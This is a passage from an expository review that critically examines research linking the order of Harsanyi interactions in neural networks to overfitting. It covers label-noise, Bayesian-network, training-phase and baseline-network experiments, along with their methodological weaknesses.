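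The benefit also depends on which layer is penalized. When the researchers moved the penalty from an early convolutional layer to a fully connected one, VGG-13 reached only 61.4% and VGG-19 only 37.4%, about the same as with no remedy. The method roughly doubles training time as well, from 11 to 23 minutes for AlexNet and from 12 to 29 for VGG-11.

### Wrong labels

A network can usually fit a randomly wrong label only by memorizing the sample, so researchers who mislabel some samples know in advance which ones the network will overfit. Zhang and colleagues gave random wrong labels to 5% of the training samples and trained ResNets until the training loss was almost zero. Pairwise interactions were stronger on the mislabelled samples than on the others. In thousandths, the strengths were 3.64 against 2.17 on MNIST, 11.7 against 6.46 on CelebA and 2.89 against 2.57 on Tiny ImageNet.

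The way they scaled these figures may account for some of the difference. For datasets with several classes, they divided each image's interactions by the gap between that image's score for the labelled class and its average score for the others. If the network fits wrong labels with a smaller gap, which seems likely, the scaled interactions rise even when the interactions themselves do not. The gap would have to be 11% smaller to explain the whole difference on Tiny ImageNet, and 40% smaller on MNIST.

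Unlike these measurements, later ones separate interactions by Harsanyi order. In *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained AlexNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-11 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% wrong labels. Networks trained on more wrong labels usually had stronger high-order interactions. But these strengths are averaged over training samples in general, so they do not show whether the increase comes from the mislabelled ones.

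Zhou and colleagues also found that networks trained on data with fewer wrong labels learned order-one interactions faster. They measured progress by how closely a network's interactions at each epoch resembled its final ones. A network that takes many epochs to memorize wrong labels keeps changing for longer, so it may appear slower by this measure even if it learned the useful simple patterns just as early.

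In the May 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues compared 100 mislabelled samples with 100 original ones and found interactions of much higher order on the mislabelled ones. According to the appendix, however, they mislabelled the 100 samples in each class on which a trained network was least confident, changing each label to the class the network ranked second. Such samples may have produced high-order interactions even with their correct labels, and the experiment has no control for this. The amount of label noise is also unclear, because the main text gives 0.17% of the training samples, but 100 per class is about 1.7% of MNIST and 2% of CIFAR-10.

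#### Is memorizing a wrong label ordinary overfitting?

A network trained on wrong labels tends to learn complex patterns. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". Its ears and whiskers are evidence for "cat", and the network needs those simple patterns to classify all the other cats. To output "dog", it has to use something that distinguishes this photograph from the others, and a combination of many patches does this better than any single patch. That combination must also outweigh the evidence for "cat".

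The label-noise experiments are good evidence that networks use high-order interactions to memorize contradictory labels, but much weaker evidence of how often ordinary overfitting takes that form. Ordinary overfitting can involve much simpler interactions. If most training photographs of boats happen to have a dark corner, a network may learn to treat a dark corner as a sign of a boat. If the corner is a single patch, this is an interaction of order one, and it fails on new photographs. Conversely, a network may need a complex interaction to classify a rare but correctly labelled image, and that interaction can help it classify similar test images.

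### Bayesian and standard networks

Ren and colleagues tested their argument about weight noise with three kinds of paired comparison, using small networks on two tabular datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10:

- **Removing noise from a trained Bayesian network.** They fixed each weight at its mean to make a standard network. Both networks have the same training and the same average weights, so only the noise differs.
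- **Adding noise to a trained standard network.** They kept its weights as the means and gave every weight in a layer the same variance, taken from the average in a trained Bayesian network. Again only the noise differs, but the network never had a chance to adapt to it.
- **Training both kinds separately.** They trained a standard and a Bayesian version of LeNet, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and compared them at equal training accuracy.

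High-order interactions were much weaker in the Bayesian network in every comparison. The first two kinds of comparison show what noise does to a finished network, not what a network learns. Their results may also be partly due to the researchers averaging the output probabilities over ten random draws of the weights. If an interaction is positive in some draws and negative in others, much of it cancels in the average. This should shrink high-order interactions the most because they fluctuate the most.

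Only the comparison between the two separately trained networks tests what networks learn. Matching their training accuracy is a sensible control, because a network that had learned less would probably have fewer complex interactions. But two networks with the same accuracy can differ in confidence. Ren and colleagues measured absolute strength on the log-odds scale, so a less confident network tends to have weaker interactions at every order. Besides adding noise, Bayesian training penalizes weight distributions that move away from a standard Gaussian, and the comparison doesn't show which of the two suppresses the high-order interactions.

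The researchers compared interactions, not test accuracy on ordinary samples, so these experiments don't show that the Bayesian networks overfit less. They did test resistance to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input meant to cause a mistake. With the weight noise left in, accuracy under attack was 77.5% against 75.2% on census data, and 53.5% against 50.5% on TV news data.

### Learning one known interaction

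With real images, nobody knows which interactions a network should learn. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by training a five-layer network on an artificial task with ten binary inputs. The correct output was 1 if all m inputs in a chosen set were 1, and 0 otherwise, so the task contained exactly one interaction, of order m.

When m was small, the network usually learned the interaction directly. When m was large, it first learned wrong low-order interactions, then moved to higher orders and gradually removed the mistakes. The regression model in the NeurIPS paper predicts this detour, so the result supports that model, although the network and the task are tiny.

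The training set contained all 1,024 possible inputs, leaving none for testing, so this experiment cannot support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that high-order interactions are less likely to generalize to test data. The network had largely corrected its mistakes by the end of training, which suggests that stopping early could leave a network with a poor approximation to a complex rule, a problem closer to underfitting.

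In this task, more complex rules also output 1 for fewer inputs. If m is 3, the correct output is 1 for 128 of the 1,024 inputs. If m is 9, it is 1 for only two, so the network gets little signal about the rule, and failing to learn it adds little to the loss. Training on those two inputs more often would reveal how much of the detour is due to order itself.

### Which samples produce complex interactions

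High-order interactions do not appear on every sample. In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) call a sample "confusing" for a network if many high-order interactions with opposing effects emerge on it as the network overfits. To identify such samples, they calculated the average order of each sample's interactions, weighted by strength.

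They then compared pairs of networks that differed in only one way and checked whether the same test samples had a high average order in both. The networks were ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a small BERT model on movie reviews.

| Difference between the two networks | What they shared | Confusing samples |
|---|---|---|
| Low-layer weights | Architecture, initial high-layer weights, training data | Very different |
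| Training data | Architecture, low-layer weights, initial high-layer weights | More similar |
| Initial high-layer weights | Architecture, low-layer weights, training data | Similar |
| Architecture above the low layers | Low-layer weights, training data | Similar |

In ResNet-56, the "low layers" were the first nine. In another test on CIFAR-10, sharing only the first layer was enough to give two networks similar sets of confusing samples, even though they had trained on different sets of 1,000 images.

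The order of a sample's interactions is an unreliable guide to whether a network will classify it correctly, which complicates the link between order and overfitting. Networks with similar accuracy had high-order interactions on different samples, so a high order does not simply mean that a sample is difficult or mislabelled. Zhang and colleagues also found that networks classified some confusing samples with high confidence, and that some samples with a high loss had only a few interactions.

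The claim about randomness goes further than the experiments support. In the swaps, the researchers copied low-layer weights from already trained networks, so the networks shared learned features, not just a random starting point.

The measurement may also exaggerate the role of the low layers. For images, the input variables were patches of features inside the network rather than patches of the original picture. Two networks have the same variables to mask only when they share the layers below that point, so some of the similarity between such networks could come from measuring the same variables. The BERT results are less open to this objection, because the researchers masked word embeddings, which enter the network below the block whose weights they swapped. Masking pixels would show whether the choice of variables affected the image results.

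## Measurements taken during ordinary training

The lab's account of overfitting depends on the claim that high-order interactions carry over poorly to new data. The researchers tested this claim by comparing interactions on training and test samples, then tracked how the mix of orders changes as networks train.

### How well interactions of each order carry over

For one class and one order, Zhou and colleagues averaged the effect of each interaction over the training samples, and did the same for the test samples. They compared the two lists of averages with the Jaccard similarity,

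similarity = Σ min(a_S, b_S) / Σ max(a_S, b_S),

where a_S is the average effect of the set S on training samples and b_S its average on test samples. Positive and negative effects have separate entries, so two averages with opposite signs do not overlap at all. If two interactions average 3 and 1 in training but 2 and 2 in testing, the similarity is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. Identical lists score 1.

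The similarity usually fell as the order rose, both in small networks trained on census and TV news data and in three image classifiers trained on MNIST. In the May 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues found the same decline on MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and a dataset of bird photographs (CUB-200-2011), using the first ten classes of each.

There is another possible explanation. High-order interactions may simply be noisier, in which case their averages would differ between any two sets of samples, including two sets of training samples. The table shows how far noise alone can lower the similarity. It assumes that every interaction of a given order has the same true effect in both sets, and that the averages differ only by independent Gaussian sampling errors. (The calculation is not in the lab's papers.)

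| Sampling error, relative to the true effect | Expected similarity |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.35 |
| No true effect, only noise | 0.17 |

The lab's own results make this explanation plausible. When Zhou and colleagues added slight Gaussian noise to the inputs, the variance of interactions rose roughly exponentially with order. High-order interactions were also more likely to change sign under adversarial attack. Images add another difficulty because a patch is a fixed position, while the object moves from one photograph to the next. The more patches an interaction involves, the less often they will all cover the same parts of the object.

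A simple control would be to split the training set in half and calculate the similarity between the halves. If it falls with order as steeply as the similarity between training and test data, the decline has little to do with the difference between those two sets. None of the lab's papers that use this measure reports such a comparison in its main text. Even if noise explains the decline, high-order interactions that vary this much from sample to sample are still an unreliable basis for a prediction. But they would then be unstable in training and test data alike, rather than fitted to accidents of the training set.

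### The two phases

For the May 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues trained seven networks on six datasets of images, film reviews and 3D shapes, for 512 epochs each. They measured interactions among ten randomly sampled variables per input and saw the same sequence in every network:

1. Before training, most of the interaction strength is at middle orders, which gives the distribution a spindle shape.
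2. In the first phase, middle- and high-order interactions fade and low-order ones grow, until the network has almost nothing else.
3. In the second phase, interactions of gradually increasing order appear.

Ren and colleagues repeated the observation for the NeurIPS paper, mostly over 256 epochs. Some of these runs departed slightly from ordinary training, because the researchers randomly reset the labels of 1% of the training samples in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5% in the bird dataset to make overfitting more visible. They describe no such change for Tiny ImageNet, the film reviews or the 3D shapes, where the phases also appeared. They measured the interactions on 50 test samples per dataset, so the rising complexity is in the networks' responses to inputs that were not used in training.

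The measured order of a pattern can be far below the number of patches that the network actually combines, because only some patches are sampled. For most image datasets, the researchers divided a layer's features into 64 patches and drew ten from the central 36. The other 54 patches stay visible in every masked version. A pattern that needs nine central patches will include, on average, only 2.5 of the sampled ones, so it would typically be measured as order two or three. The trend over training may still hold, but the boundary between simple and complex patterns is less clear than it appears in the plots.

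#### Why the initial distribution is a spindle

The initial spindle shape comes largely from the number of possible interactions at each order. Ten variables form 10 sets of order one, 45 of order two, 252 of order five and one of order ten. The plots show the total strength at each order, and Zhang and colleagues prove that these totals are proportional to the counts, assuming that the interactions of an untrained network are Gaussian noise with equal variance. Under the same assumption, a plot of the average strength per interaction would be flat.

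In the NeurIPS paper, Ren and colleagues assume output noise that doubles an interaction's variance with each added variable. This noise also produces a spindle, but with its peak at order six instead of five. Under either noise assumption, a table of random numbers would have the same shape, so the spindle is a sign of noise and reveals little about neural networks in particular. Its disappearance during training is more informative because it shows the network replacing noise with a simpler, more orderly response to masking.

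#### The alignment with the loss gap

Zhang and colleagues marked the epoch at which the gap between test and training loss began to widen and took it as the end of the first phase. Their report that the second phase begins when the gap starts to widen is therefore true by definition.

However, the definition of that epoch does not determine which interactions the network has at that point. Most of the networks had lost their high-order interactions just before it and had only the simplest ones left. They could instead have begun to add complex interactions long before the gap opened, or long after. A stricter test would locate the boundary from the interactions alone, for instance at the epoch with the lowest average order, before looking at the loss curves. Even close agreement would not establish whether complex interactions widen the gap or whether both accompany the later, finer stages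 of fitting.

The preprint's title calls this moment the "starting point" of learning overfitted features, but stopping training there could miss later improvement on new data. Zhang and colleagues write that test accuracy keeps rising in the second phase, because the network learns useful and overfitted features at the same time. Suppose the training loss falls from 1.0 to 0.5 while the test loss falls from 1.1 to 0.8. The gap between them triples, from 0.1 to 0.3, yet the network does better on new data.

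### Two shapes of distribution

To separate useful interactions from overfitted ones that may appear alongside them, *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the two kinds have different distributions over orders. Under this hypothesis, generalizable interactions are decay-shaped, strongest at order one and weaker at each higher order, while non-generalizable ones are spindle-shaped, strongest at the middle orders. This refines the earlier claim by linking overfitting mainly to the middle orders and allowing for a few complex interactions that generalize.

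In the first test, Cheng and colleagues took the distribution of interactions later in training and subtracted the decay-shaped distribution from the end of the first phase. The difference was spindle-shaped. They interpret this as the distribution of interactions the network learns while overfitting, but some of the new interactions must be useful if test accuracy is still rising.

Their scaling of the data also helps to produce this shape. They divided all strengths by the total strength of order-one interactions at the same point in training, so the order-one total is always 1 and growth at order one cannot show up in the difference. If interactions of orders one and five both doubled in strength, the scaled figures would not change. Order ten has only one possible set, so its difference also tends to be small. The method would therefore give roughly this shape, small at both ends and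 larger in the middle, for many kinds of change. They also took the absolute value of the difference, so an order that lost strength would look the same as one that gained it.

For the second test, they injected what they call non-generalizable representations into trained networks, either by adding Gaussian noise to the weights or by adding adversarial perturbations to the inputs. In both cases, the resulting changes in the interactions were spindle-shaped and grew with the size of the disturbance.

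A network does not learn random weight noise from its training data, and the counting argument already predicts a spindle for such noise. Cheng and colleagues defend the substitution by arguing that a feature learned to fit one or two odd samples acts like noise on all the others. This is plausible but needs testing, which they could have done by adding a few mislabelled samples to the training set, continuing the training and measuring the new interactions on other images.

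They also fitted a mixture of the two shapes to real networks. The spindle part has two adjustable numbers, for its width and height. The decay part has two more and uses the regression model from the NeurIPS paper, with the interactions of the fully trained network as input. The mixture fits well, and adding noise to a network enlarges the spindle part while hardly changing the decay part. But the fit involves no comparison with test samples, so they separate interactions by shape and then label one shape "generalizable". Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the shapes describe a general trend and do not determine whether any particular interaction generalizes.

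One network, the small language model BERT-Medium, did not follow the usual sequence. It started with very low-order interactions instead of a spindle, probably because it had already learned simple patterns from a large body of text before the experiment. Most language models in use go through such pretraining, so the first phase may not apply when someone fine-tunes one.

### Checking interactions against a second network

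He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Towards the Three-Phase Dynamics of Generalization Power of a DNN*, where they judge each interaction separately. They describe the earlier experiments behind the claim about order, on label noise and robustness to input noise, as not rigorous enough. They instead train a second, baseline network on the test set, and count an interaction in the original network as generalizable if it is also salient in the baseline, on the same input and with the same sign.

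By this measure, high-order interactions generalized less well than low-order ones in most of the networks they list, which include image classifiers and language models. He and colleagues then followed the generalizable share of interaction strength through training, and divided the earlier second phase in two:

| Phase | What the network learns | Generalizable share | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
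| 1 | Simple interactions, while initial noise disappears | Rises | Falls |
| 2 | Simple and more complex interactions together | Falls | Falls, but ever more slowly |
| 3 | Almost only complex interactions | Falls further | Stays level or rises |

This fits the loss curves better than the two-phase account, because the harmful stage now begins when the test loss stops improving.

An interaction can also appear in one network but not another for reasons unrelated to the data. Chen and colleagues found that even repeated extractions from a single network often give different interactions, so some interactions will fail the test only because the extraction produced a different split between AND and OR. Training several baselines and accepting a match with any of them helps, but He and colleagues point out that it is then unclear whether an interaction that appears in only one of many baselines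 should count. If each baseline independently had an even chance of containing a given interaction, the interaction would pass half the time with one baseline and 88% of the time with three. A comparison with another network trained on the *same* training set would show how much disagreement is normal, and whether it too rises with order.

#### Do these interactions cause the loss gap?

To test whether non-generalizable interactions cause overfitting, He and colleagues subtracted them from the network's output scores and recalculated the losses. The training loss rose and the test loss barely changed, so the gap between them shrank considerably. They conclude that learning non-generalizable interactions is a "direct cause" of the gap.

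The result shows that the gap lies in the interactions that the baseline network lacks. These interactions help on training samples but do little for test samples, as overfitted patterns should. If removing them had raised both losses equally, the theory would have had a serious problem.

However, the comparison is uneven because the baseline network was trained on the test samples and their correct labels, but not on the training samples. On a test image, the procedure keeps interactions that agree with a network already trained on that image and its label, which protects the test loss. On a training image, it keeps only interactions that a network not trained on that image would also encode, which pushes the training loss up towards the level of an ordinary test loss. The gap would probably narrow somewhat even if the removed interactions were a mixture of good and bad. Training the baseline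 on a third, separate set of samples would remove the imbalance. Removing randomly chosen interactions of the same total strength would be another useful control.

The word "cause" is also too strong for this kind of experiment, because the researchers edited the scores of a finished network and did not prevent any network from learning the interactions. The interaction loss in the dropout paper came closer to preventing this learning, although it penalized interactions of all orders.

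Parts of the report are also still an early draft. It refers readers to appendices whose numbers are placeholders, and it says the researchers have not evaluated models with more than 1 billion parameters, although its experiments list Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.1-8B, which have 1.7 and 8 billion. The language-model experiments need a clearer description before readers can rely much on the results.

### Proposed uses

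Ren and colleagues suggest tracking the order of interactions on each training sample and treating a rise in high-order interactions as a sign that the network is overfitting that sample. Developers could then remove the sample or stop training on it early. Zhang and colleagues treat positive and negative interactions that nearly cancel out as a second warning sign, and argue that a confident prediction based on them may be untrustworthy. He and colleagues also propose early stopping.

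These are still proposals. None of the three papers reports that stopping training or removing samples on this basis produced a better network. The usual method is to stop when the loss on held-out data no longer improves, which takes little compute and directly measures performance on unseen data. Ren and colleagues report that computing interactions takes 35 to 40 seconds per input on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, checking all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once would take about three weeks, whereas training the network takes less than 12 hours. Checking a few suspicious samples is more realistic. Interactions could have an advantage where labelled data are too scarce to hold any back, because measuring an interaction's order requires no test set.

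### Simple functions first, and late generalization

Researchers outside the lab, using quite different measures of simplicity, have also found that networks learn simple things first. In 2019, Kalimeris and colleagues at Harvard showed that a linear classifier can account for almost all of a network's early progress, and that the network retains this simple part as it learns more complex functions. Belrose and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks first learn simple statistics of their data, such as averages and correlations between pairs of pixels. When they edited images of one class to match another class's simple statistics, networks early in training classified them as the second class. This work supports the lab's general account of the order in which networks learn, without relying on masking, baselines or the choice of ten variables, but it does not imply that what a network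 learns late is overfitted.

Grokking is the clearest case where stopping training when the gap between training and test loss opens would be a mistake. In 2022, Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on arithmetic tasks such as division modulo 97. One network fitted its training examples almost perfectly within a thousand steps, but needed close to a million to do equally well on new ones. If a developer had stopped training when the gap opened, the network would have memorized the training answers without learning the general rule.

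The order of interactions would probably not have helped to distinguish a network that has memorized the answer from one that calculates it. Each problem consists of two numbers, and the answer depends on both, so either network would rely mainly on an interaction of order two.
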